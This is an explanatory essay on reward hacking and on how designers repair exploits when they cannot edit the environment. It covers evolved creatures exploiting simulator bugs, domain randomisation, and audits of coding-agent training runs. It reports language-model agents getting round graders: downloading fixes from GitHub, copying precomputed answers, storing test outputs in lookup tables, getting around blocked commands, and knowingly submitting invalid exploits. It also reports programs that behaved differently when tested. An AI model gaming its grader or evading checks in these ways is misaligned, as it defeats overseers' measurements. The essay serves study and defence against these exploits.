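# Repairing reward exploits when the environment cannot be edited

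## Reward exploits and the places where they can be repaired

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that brought more of it. Designers have long used the method for robots and game-playing systems, and they increasingly use it for large language models. The reward seldom captures everything the designers want, and sometimes an agent finds a way to collect it without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then.

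When an agent works in a simulator, its designers can often stop an exploit by changing the simulated world. They mostly cannot change the environment when the agent works in a real warehouse, on other companies' software or under a tax code, but they can still change what earns it reward, how they train it and which actions they permit. How well such changes work depends on what counts as an exploit and as a repair.

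### A robot that scans the same parcel twice

A warehouse robot carries parcels from a shelf to a truck. A barcode scanner stands beside the truck, and the robot earns one point each time the scanner beeps. A shift lasts 100 time steps and a round trip takes 10, so a robot that works as intended loads 10 parcels and earns 10 points. Suppose another robot carries a single parcel to the scanner, arrives at step 5, and passes it under the beam every second step until the shift ends, earning 48 points without loading any parcels.

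*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes settings of this kind as a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. It has a set of states S (where the robot and the parcels are), a set of actions A (move, grip, scan, release), and a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. The reward function R assigns points to states and actions. The paper adds a second function, R*, which scores what the designer wants and is never observed by the agent. In the warehouse, R counts beeps and R* counts loaded parcels, so R is a proxy reward. A policy, written π, is the agent's learned way of choosing actions, and J(π, R) is the expected total reward under R when the agent follows π.

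An exploit is then a policy that scores high on R and low on R*. High and low compared with what? Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, answer with a base policy, π₀, which stands for the ordinary behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the proxy. Among robots that move parcels the way human porters do, beeps and loaded parcels rise together, which is why anyone would think of paying for beeps. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward below what the base policy achieves. For a single policy π this gives two conditions:

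J(π, R) > J(π₀, R) and J(π, R*) < J(π₀, R*)

The rescanning robot meets both conditions, with 48 against the baseline's 10 on the first and 0 against 10 on the second. Without the baseline in the definition, rewarding the exact opposite of the goal would also count as hacking, and so would training an agent that was merely mediocre.

It also separates cases that look alike. Leike and colleagues built a grid version of the parcel trick, in which a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise and can step back and forth over one tile instead of sailing round the track. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the same grid to language models as text. In one episode GPT-5-mini fell into a two-cell loop after step 36 and stayed there, although its written reasoning noted the oscillation. GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 points of visible reward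 on this track, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which sailed proper laps, averaged 24.07. Because GPT-5-mini did worse than Qwen on both R and R*, its looping was an ordinary poor policy, even though it looked like an exploit. A better search for reward would lead away from this loop but toward a true exploit.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank any pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the true ranking. If it rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two. The paper proves that when every randomised policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only if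 it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is constant. For any finite set of policies, at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of reward functions exists. The standard is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if any pair of policies is ranked in opposite orders, whether or not training will find the exploit.

None of this depends on what the agent knows. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly defined cheating on evaluations in 2025 by whether the model violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. However, the agent's knowledge matters a good deal for repair.

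### Four places to intervene

The warehouse owner can make an environment repair by changing T, for example by installing a scanner that ignores any barcode it has already read. The rescanning robot then earns 1 point, and the honest one still earns 10. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an equivalent repair in which developers of coding agents delete the part of a project's version history that contains the answer.

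The owner can instead change the reward function R to reward the robot for parcels on the truck. But something has to detect the parcels, and if that is a scale, the robot can earn the reward by loading bricks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives two general reasons for the difficulty. Agents and designers usually confirm that a goal has been met through imperfect perceptions of it, and the reward has to be computed somewhere physical, in a sensor or a set of transistors, where an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it. The grader, meaning whatever program, model or person computes the reward, is therefore also part of the robot's environment.

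A third option is to change the policy and leave the scanner and the payment as they are. The owner might train the robot on recordings of honest shifts or, if a language model steers it, add "scan each parcel once" to its instructions. Çağatan and Zhao normally left the goal of the boat race out of their prompts. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its average score on R* rose from −9.06 to 21.96, a large gain that still left it far below the 48.42 of the Thinking version, which had no such hint. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven leading agents machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts. Judges classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid results cut that by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents often submitted exploits they had themselves recognised as invalid. An instruction can supply missing information, but it seems to do much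 less for an agent that already has the information and uses the exploit anyway.

Finally, the owner can restrict A. Suppose an interlock disables the scan action for nine steps after each scan. The honest robot scans only every ten steps, so the interlock doesn't affect it. The other robot can now scan its one parcel only ten times, so it earns 10, the same as the honest robot. The exploit no longer earns extra reward, but the reward doesn't favour loading parcels either, so the interlock probably needs a better R alongside it.

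Changes to R and changes to training or instructions both count as objective repairs, because both alter what the agent is pushed or told to pursue. A limit on A is an action constraint. These categories are not sharply separated. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes StarCraft II agents that left the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The designers changed the boundary, but if they had penalised the agents for leaving instead, the fix would have been a change to the reward. Developers also make repairs in several places at once. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports training examples that discourage cheating, cleaned environments, a search for exploits before training and audits during it.

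### The argument about exploits in the world

The worry about agents outside simulators can be put as an argument:

1. When agents exploited simulators, designers fixed the problem by editing T.
2. In the world, T is mostly not the designer's to edit.
3. Repair must therefore move to the objective.
4. Nobody has shown that objective repairs are reliable.

Conclusion: exploits in the world have no repair that designers can count on.

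Premise 1 oversimplifies the history. Peter Whidden, one of the researchers in Dharna and colleagues' collection, trained an agent to play Pokémon Red with a bonus for unfamiliar screens, and the agent stayed in the starting town watching animated water and flowers. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as unfamiliar, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. This change repaired the objective without editing the game, and it worked, at least for this exploit.

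The word "mostly" in premise 2 matters because people can change some parts of the environment. The warehouse owner can buy a new scanner, and an AI company controls the containers in which its coding agents train. A software vendor or a legislature can sometimes change what a designer can't, though on its own schedule. Another objection is that the comparison with simulators is irrelevant because the world has no simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues reply that the underlying problem was the designer's false assumption about the surroundings, not the bug itself. A traffic-routing agent could similarly exploit a false assumption that the road network's software has no security holes.

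The step to premise 3 overlooks action constraints, which change neither T nor the objective. Laidlaw and colleagues think constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the right constraints and weights. They may be right in general, but an interlock on a scanner is easier to specify than "do what the owner wants", and how often real cases resemble the interlock is an empirical question. The step also assumes that the designer controls the objective. The designer does not fully control it if a customer's signature confirms delivery, because the customer is then part of the grader.

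The argument depends mostly on premise 4. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) said that in simple systems such failures "can be corrected without too much harm" during development, but expected worse from complicated rewards and agents that act over longer periods. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) held that improving a learned reward could in principle remove its loopholes, and called success in practice one of the biggest open questions. Recent writing is more pessimistic. According to the essay *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), the number of possible exploits grows with the agent's range of action, and people who fix exploits by hand are competing with optimisers that become more powerful every year. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) looks for a structural cause of the familiar cycle in which each patch is followed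 by a new exploit.

These arguments apply to environment repair as well as objective repair. If no finite list of patches is enough, then no finite list of simulator patches is enough either, and environment repair is not the gold standard that premise 1 suggests. The institutional-design essay also grants that the limit may be very far away and that a great deal of practical improvement is still available. So "unproven" has to mean that objective repairs fail tests a good repair should pass, not just that they lack a guarantee.

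### Five tests of a repair

1. *The repair stops the known exploit.* It also has to leave the honest job possible, since unplugging the scanner stops rescanning as well. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) builds this into its procedure for coding tasks, where a new check counts as a repair only if the correct solution passes it and the exploit fails it. The second half is easy to neglect. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small testbed, every intervention pushed hacking below 20%, but a strict version of one prompting method also drove the true reward to zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that a report of reward hacking should state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

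2. *It stops close variants.* A cheap scanner that stores only the last barcode defeats the robot with one parcel and loses to a robot that alternates two. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) ran 100 rounds of exploiting and patching in five simulated settings modelled on historical rules. Many patches addressed the visible wording of a rule, and in the patent and credit-card settings the models adapted to the new wording and kept the old mechanism.

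3. *It holds in environments that the agent did not meet in training.* One encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which used steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that researchers strengthen or weaken to change its behaviour. Vectors taken from coding tasks also worked against reward hacking in natural-language tasks. Good scores in one place can mislead, though. In Çağatan and Zhao's shutdown task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect safety score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect. Relabel the tile and the safety might well disappear.

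4. *It holds under a stronger optimiser.* A weak learner may never stumble on rescanning, and a repair tested only on weak learners can pass for that reason alone. Dharna and colleagues report an agent in the dungeon game NetHack whose exploit earlier algorithms had not found; its developers suspected that their more powerful method of exploration had exposed it.

5. *It holds when the model believes nobody is checking.* Leike and colleagues built a grid for this in which a shortcut crosses a tile that costs 30 points, but only in the half of the episodes when a supervisor is present. With the supervisor away the shortcut earns R = 47, while R*, which always subtracts the fine, is 17, as *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) sets out.

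A gap between R and R* on that grid does not show that a model behaves differently when supervised. All four models that Çağatan and Zhao tested took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on R and 13.39 on R*, a difference of about 15, as expected if R omits a 30-point penalty half the time. To detect a repair that lasts only under observation, a tester has to compare behaviour with and without the supervisor. Even an agent that cannot reason explicitly can fail this comparison. Dharna and colleagues describe an older experiment in which researchers bred self-copying programs, tested each mutant in isolation and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the programs had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop copying during the test.

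## Fixing the simulator after an exploit

Much of the documented experience with environment repair comes from digital evolution, a family of methods that breed simulated bodies or computer programs. The researcher starts with a random population, scores every member with a fitness function, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. The fitness function serves as a proxy reward, and a population can come to exploit it much as a reinforcement learning agent can. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents 32 first-hand anecdotes that Lehman, Clune and colleagues selected from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection is good evidence of how particular repairs went but not of how often repairs succeed.

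### Bugs that an edit removed

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and scored them on how fast they swam. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which treats speed and acceleration as constant during each short time step and then updates both. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly and move through the water at impossible speeds.

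A few lines of algebra show where the energy came from. Treat the twitching part as a unit mass on a spring, with position x, velocity v and frequency ω, so that its acceleration is −ω²x and its energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). One Euler step of length h gives

x′ = x + hv and v′ = v − hω²x

Substitute these into the energy formula and the cross terms cancel, which leaves

E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E

A real spring would keep its energy E constant, but the simulated one gains energy at every step, and the gain rises with the square of the frequency. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a slow paddle at ω = 2 radians per second gains about 4% in a second, which the water's drag would hide. At ω = 20, the energy grows about fiftyfold in the same time. Shorter steps only slow the growth. The finished simulator used a more accurate integration rule, which estimates the error at each step and adjusts the step length to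 match.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited an error in the collision code that threw them into the air when the corners of two of their own body parts knocked together in a certain way. Sims patched this bug too, and the creatures went on to evolve many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots built from cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a handful of cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed those cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step. The minimum size is the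 crudest of these changes because it also rules out small robots that would have moved without exploiting the simulator.

In NERO, a 2005 video game whose robots evolve during play, players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. The robots instead evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the third-party game engine. After NERO's developers closed the loophole, the robots walked around the walls.

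Some of the cases in the collection involve no software bug. When Sims scored creatures on their average speed over the ground for ten simulated seconds, tall rigid bodies evolved that fell over, as a real tower would, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the clock started, with friction and muscle forces switched off until its centre of mass stopped sinking. This removed the stored energy, so falling no longer scored. The edit counts as an environment repair because it changed the conditions of the trial and kept the reward for speed. It is a borderline case, though, since Peter Krcah addressed a similar problem with jumping creatures by changing the score.

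Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying how neural networks learn new things without forgetting old ones. They rewarded networks for eating food and punished them for eating poison. Each generation they reshuffled which objects were edible, so that a network would have to learn this during its lifetime. But the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory inputs. The researchers had unintentionally presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other item. They randomised the order and the problem went away.

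### What the easy cases had in common

These researchers could change the code, or at least the part that mattered, which is less common than it sounds. In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial physics engine, and creatures again evolved movements too violent for the engine to handle. Numerical errors built up until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey worked for the company that sold the engine, but they didn't rewrite it for the experiment. Instead, they stopped the trial of any creature that caused too many engine warnings, and checked for absurdly high speeds. They expected any system of this kind to need such checks, whichever engine it used. These checks can keep an exploit from being rewarded without fixing the bug, but only if the exploit leaves a sign that somebody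 thought to look for.

Researchers may also be able to change the code without having the authority to do so. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved programs to play the Atari game Q*bert, a commercial product the team had not written. One program jumped off the platform to lure an enemy into following it. The game awarded points for the enemy and, because of a known bug, did not deduct a life, so the program could repeat the move until the trial reached its limit of 100,000 frames. Another program found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the next. The platforms began to blink and the game rapidly awarded points, raising the record score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known of this bug.

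Lehman and colleagues report no fix for either bug. Someone could perhaps have patched a copy of the game, but researchers use Atari games as a shared benchmark, so scores on a patched copy would not be comparable with anyone else's. The frame limit ended each trial but did not make the exploit any less rewarding.

Fast reruns also help, because the researcher can only judge an edit by rerunning the search and seeing what evolves next. A typical run took Taylor and Massey four to eight hours on one ordinary PC. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment on a physical robot that needed 65 hours to evolve simple collision avoidance. A designer who has to wait that long after each patch will not test many, and batteries and motors wear out in the meantime.

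The last advantage was that real physics gave the designers a known standard of correct behaviour. They knew that twitching doesn't create energy and that a robot can't wiggle up a sheer wall, so they could tell when something was wrong and when they had fixed it. But they still had to look at the behaviour itself. In *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a university laboratory, a student's graph showed the fitness of simulated soft robots rising and levelling off as expected. Only a video revealed that the best robot was using a physics bug to fly.

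Sometimes a good score is suspicious. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and the search produced near-perfect solutions almost at once, although the problem should have been hard. The evolved controllers applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, which resulted in a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues say the episode led to ideas about using evolution to find bugs in software. They do not report that Feldt corrected the calculation or ran the search again.

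### Patches that did not hold

William Punch and a group of physicists failed to repair their model even though they could compare it with real physics. They wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped buckyball molecule, and used a well-vetted model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search found a very low-energy arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model to forbid this. The next run found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

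Two rounds are too few to show that the model was beyond repair, and a third patch might have fixed it. But the edit covered less than the one for Sims's swimmers. A better integration rule reduces the energy error for every movement a creature could make, including movements nobody has seen yet, whereas a rule against atoms sharing a point prevents only that violation. The physicists could recognise a violation when they saw one, but to exclude all of them, they would have had to write much of what they knew about carbon into the model.

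Charles Ofria ran the earlier experiment in which self-copying programs stopped copying when they recognised the test's inputs. Ofria wanted to hold copying rates steady to study how the programs cope with mutations, and had the code, the authority to change it, fast reruns and a precise standard for the repair. Ofria first drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment, so that the programs could no longer tell the two apart.

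That helped, but copying rates still rose. The programs sped up their copying by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them only part of the time. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during the test, and if it passed, it copied faster than its rivals afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test. He instead tracked copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removed any program that would have outpaced its ancestors, so a program could no longer survive by happening to look slow during a test.

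### Varying what the designer does not trust

All of these repairs require somebody to find the exploit first. Jakobi proposed a way of building simulators that doesn't require this. The designer first lists the interactions the task needs, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and models them roughly. Everything else is in the simulator only because the program needs some value for it. The designer changes those values drastically from one trial to the next, so that a controller relying on them does well in some trials and badly in others. The designer also varies the listed interactions slightly between trials, so that controllers learn to tolerate errors in the model. A controller's fitness is its average over many trials.

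Whether this makes an exploit unprofitable is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the exploit works in a fraction q of the simulated worlds. It earns G where it works and L where it fails, while the intended behaviour earns H everywhere. Relying on the exploit is a losing strategy if

qG + (1 − q)L < H

With the scores from Q*bert, and L set to zero, the exploit would have to fail in more than 97% of game versions before honest play scored higher on average. So making an exploit unreliable is not enough when its reward is large. Ofria's randomised test had the same problem, because programs that were caught half the time still gained more from the other half.

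The method worked very well in Jakobi's own experiment, where scores had a natural ceiling. A small wheeled robot had to drive down a corridor, notice a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. Instead of simulating the junction, Jakobi had the simulated robot drive down one corridor and then appear in the middle of another, facing its wall. A real robot would have the mouth of the first corridor behind it, where the simulation had a wall, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that part of the wall change arbitrarily between trials. The simulator took about 300 lines of code. Evolving a controller in it took about four hours, compared with more than 17 months on a real robot. The evolved controller then completed 60 out of 60 trials in a real maze, some of them in a corridor narrower than any in the simulation.

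The variation has to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues added extra noise to the simulator in every trial. Because the noise was always present, controllers evolved that relied on it and failed on the real robot.

In Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*| the same approach handles an eight-legged robot with sixteen motors.

Most of what a legged robot can do is very hard to simulate, such as legs colliding, the belly dragging, or some legs pushing against others. Jakobi modelled movement accurately only for good walking, and designed the rest of the simulator so that bad walking scored poorly. The simulator was badly wrong about a dragging belly, but no successful controller made the robot drag its belly, and the evolved controllers transferred to the real robot.

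Jakobi thought the hardest part was identifying what needed to vary, since the arbitrary parts of a simulator are often subtle by-products of the modelling. For example, if Sims had varied the drag of the water and the weight of the blocks in every trial of his swimmers, Euler's method would still have added energy in all of them. Varying the step length would not have helped much either, because a step of any length adds some energy. Sims would have needed to switch between integration methods, including some that lose energy, and a designer would think of doing that only if they already partly suspected the bug.

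Roboticists now use much the same idea, on a larger scale, under the name of domain randomisation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of concepts and techniques, writes the aim as choosing the policy π that maximises

E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here ξ stands for the simulator's settings, such as friction and mass, and J now depends on them. The designer draws ξ from the distribution p, and E is the average over the draws.

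The best-known demonstration is *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), which trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand. The training varied masses between 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values and friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times, and added delays and small random forces to stand in for effects that the simulator left out. In ten trials on the physical hand, the policy achieved a median of 13 rotations in a row, compared with 0 for a policy trained without any randomisation and 2 for one trained without the physics variations. Training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience and 50 hours of computing, compared with 3 years and 1.5 hours without it.

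This is strong evidence that randomisation helps a policy transfer, but weaker evidence about exploits, because a policy that never benefited from a bug can still fail on a real hand if the simulator is inaccurate in ordinary ways. The randomised policy also did much better in simulation than on the real hand, with a simulated median of 50, the most the test allowed. With a ball, the team could get only a few rotations in a row, which they thought might be because they had not varied the settings that govern rolling.

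The hand's policy also had a memory, which complicates the arithmetic above. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the policy's internal state predicted in 80% of cases whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A policy that can identify its environment could in principle use an exploit where it works and do the task properly everywhere else. Randomisation would not remove such an exploit, though this might not matter on a real robot if the exploit fails in the real world.

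Recent work suggests that randomisation is more a supplement to measurement than a replacement for it. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained controllers for a pendulum whose mass and length they hid from the training simulator. Higher (less negative) scores were better. Controllers averaged −771 with no measurements of the target pendulum and −344 with ten measurement runs. Randomising over a wide range that included the true values, without measuring, reached only −749, apparently because a single policy for every plausible pendulum was mediocre on each.

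The target in that study was a second simulator that differed from the first in only two numbers. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomisation to help more when the simulator has the wrong structure, for instance when it omits friction or delay. That case is also more relevant to exploits. For example, Sims could not have found out from weighing the blocks that the integrator was creating energy.

*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 10,000 trials on physical robots, using models that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Varying table height and camera position helped more than varying textures and lighting. Drawing new settings at every frame also worked better than drawing them once per episode, which seems to contradict Jakobi's advice. This may be because these models first learn by copying demonstrations,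 which puts little pressure on them to exploit changes between frames, whereas Jakobi's controllers evolved under pressure for score alone.

Designers still choose the ranges largely by hand. *HyperSim* (2026) describes the tuning as tedious trial and error that often requires expertise. Automatic versions widen a range once the policy can handle the current one, but someone still has to decide which settings to include. Many teams now add real data too. Another survey titled *Physical AI* (2026) reports that training on both real and simulated demonstrations raised average success on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. It also warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies randomisation to software agents that use tools, replacing sensor noise with garbled text and faulty motors with failed calls to other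 programs.

### Exploits that obey the laws of physics

Exploits of simulated physics stop working on real hardware, which gives robots one more safeguard that nobody has to design. A creature that swims by exploiting Euler integration errors would get no free energy from real water, and a robot can't be pushed upwards by sinking into a real floor. The designer still has a robot that can't do its job, and finding this out may be expensive. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted broken hardware among their main difficulties.

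Neither hardware nor randomisation fixes an exploit that real physics allows. A tall creature falls over at any plausible friction, and would do so in a laboratory too. The warehouse robot that scans one parcel all day earns its 48 points whatever the parcel weighs. Hardware can even introduce a loophole, as when Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that depended on the manufacturing quirks of one particular chip.

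## Repairing the software environments that train language models

Companies train coding models by reinforcement learning in environments built from real software. A typical task gives the model a copy of a software project, a description of a bug and a command line, all inside a container (a closed-off area of a computer). When the model finishes editing the code, a grader runs hidden tests and gives a reward if the code passes.

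These environments are part simulator and part real world. The designers choose the task, write the grader and can rebuild the container, as Sims could rewrite his simulator. But the container holds a real operating system, compilers and project history, and it often connects to package registries, the public servers from which programmers download other people's code. The designers wrote almost none of this and mostly can't change how it works, though they can decide how much of it an agent may reach.

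### Auditing a training run in progress

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe such repairs in unusual detail in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents, in 147 environments with about 2.2 million tasks. There were too many tasks to check by hand, so the researchers audited what the agents did with them.

The team ran an audit every one to three days, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They looked for events that should never happen, such as two final grades in one session, for environments that crashed unusually often, and for known warning signs, such as a command that opened the grader's files. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and rebuilt the work of the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did. They confirmed every finding in the raw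 logs before changing anything.

Identical scores often meant that agents were giving one fixed answer. In one environment, agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended at exactly 28.74 points, the score for a program that printed "error" for every input. The best honest attempt scored only a third more.

Over the whole run, the team merged 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, the code projects that define the environments. Six of their categories concern exploits:

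| Category | Typical case | Usual repair | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked references | Feedback or an error message contains the answer | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Constant answers | One fixed answer earns much of the score | Give no credit for chance success | 16 |
| Delegation | A program "written from scratch" calls an existing tool | Check the source code and the build | 15 |
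| Recoverable solutions | The solution survives in the project's history or online | Rewrite the history, add tests only at grading, limit the network | 14 |
| Reward design | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | Reward only the final result | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stores the answers to public tests | Grade on altered or new tests | 2 |

The categories overlap, and many of the fixes had nothing to do with exploits. The team repaired crashes and similar failures in 49 environments, and wrong grades or broken tasks in 34. Those repairs matter for training too. If a faulty grader returns zero for correct work, training pushes the model away from the right answer.

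Some fixes changed the scoring rule and left the surroundings alone, so they count as objective repairs. One environment asked for a program that accepts valid cryptographic inputs and rejects invalid ones. Let p be the share of valid inputs that the program judges correctly, and q the share of invalid ones. The grader multiplied the two, so a program that accepted everything scored 1 × 0 = 0. But a program that tossed a coin for each input earned ½ × ½ = ¼ of the credit. The team calculated that such a program would score about 12,200 points, compared with 1,500 for a partial but genuine solution. In cases like this they turned to formulas such as Youden's J:

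J = p + q − 1

Under this rule, both the constant answer and the coin toss score zero.

### From the project's history to the network

Many coding tasks come from public projects. The designers pick a bug that programmers have already fixed, return the project to its state just before the fix, and ask the model to repair the bug. This setup can leak the fix through Git, which stores a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that resetting a project to an older commit moves a pointer but deletes nothing. The later commits, including the fix, stay on the disk until Git clears them out, which by default happens only after a grace period.

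Zarov and colleagues found leaks of this kind in several public task collections. They rebuilt each project so that its history contained nothing later than the starting commit. They then audited 66 sessions from one of the collections, OpenSWE. In 24 sessions, the agents had downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub, the website that hosts the original. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. The sessions with downloads were 36% of the sample but accounted for about 87% of the total reward, so training would mostly have reinforced downloading.

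This is a clear case of displacement. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports another case, in which the Qwen team at Alibaba blocked certain GitHub actions and its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

Many environments download other software during setup, so the Avalon team couldn't always cut off the network. Instead, it put a proxy outside the container. The proxy allows only requests that match a list of permitted sites, pages and request types. One list applies during setup, and a stricter one replaces it before the agent's first command. Even a permitted site can leak the answer. The public server for Go packages, for example, supplies later versions of the project the agent is supposed to fix, so the team had to block that project and its copies by name. The team did not publish a repeat of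 the 66-session count under the new rules, so it is unclear how many agents found another route.

Closing these routes can lower a model's score by much less than the share that came from using them. Naman Jain of Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, studied Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, which made up about 55 percentage points of its 87.1% score. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell only 14 points, to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve most of those bugs without the leak. If the same is true in training, a leak rewards copying even on tasks that the model could have done honestly.

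### Stored answers and the property behind them

In another Avalon environment, agents had to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. The container deliberately included the test programs and gcc, an existing C compiler that the agents' compilers needed for the final steps of translation. An agent could therefore use gcc to find the correct output for each test program and store it in a table. The designers had anticipated this and also graded each compiler on disguised copies of the tests, but the copies differed from the originals only in names and spacing. One agent wrote a table lookup that ignored these differences, so it matched all 518 disguised programs and scored 1,247 points, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289.

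The team then tried disguises that also rewrote numbers and added redundant brackets and empty statements. The table now missed 98.6% of the programs. An agent could presumably learn to ignore those changes too. Zarov and colleagues therefore consider new test programs for every build the only complete fix, since an agent can't store answers to programs that don't exist yet.

They call the general lesson "close the property, not the symptom". Here the symptom was a table that still worked after renaming. The property is that a compiler should work on new programs, and testing it on new programs checks this directly. Sims made the same kind of repair when he improved the integration rule for the swimming creatures.

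Checking that a program meets a requirement can take a lot of work. One agent's database server was supposed to be written from scratch in Rust, but it only started another server written in Python. The designers had relied on a barrier around the running program to prevent this, and the barrier had silently failed to start. If they refused to grade whenever the barrier failed, an agent could break it to escape a bad grade, so they now inspect the source code and the build instead. A Rust program may not start other programs or use libraries outside an approved set, and the container no longer includes Python. Other languages need their own versions of these checks. The checks can also be wrong, and in 23 environments the team had to fix problems such as honest programs being blocked or results being hidden.

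Some leaks are outside the environment. In a cricket-betting environment, agents won 61.8% of their bets, although the market's odds implied 57.5%. This suggests that the model had memorised some of the results during its earlier training on text, and no change to the container can remove that memory. For an insurance simulator, the team altered the details of historical storms so that agents couldn't recognise the season. This resembles Jakobi's method of varying whatever a controller should not rely on.

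### Four changes tested one at a time

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested how much such repairs reduce exploitation by giving 13 models tasks such as cleaning data, tracing a fault through server logs and speeding up a program. Each task had an honest solution and shortcuts like those in ordinary test setups. Some tasks stood alone, and others formed chains of up to seven steps. A grader outside the container recomputed the correct answer, while separate rules searched each run's log for signs of an exploit, such as a forged intermediate file, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. In one such run, OpenAI's o3 copied precomputed answers from a file that the task description had not mentioned.

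The original setup followed common practice and kept grading scripts and similar files in the same workspace as the task. Models exploited this setup in 6.5% of runs. Thaman tested four changes separately. Write-protecting the grader's files and rejecting badly formed answers worked best, cutting the rate to 3.8%. Hiding files that the task did not require cut it to 4.1%, and checking that each step had really taken place cut it to 4.4%. Randomising file names or adding one-time codes to intermediate results had the smallest effect, cutting it to 5.2%. All four changes together reduced exploits to 0.8% of runs. The models then completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before, a difference well within what chance could produce.

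If each change removed its share of exploits independently of the others, the combined rate would be about 1.3%:

6.5% × (3.8/6.5) × (4.1/6.5) × (4.4/6.5) × (5.2/6.5) ≈ 1.3%

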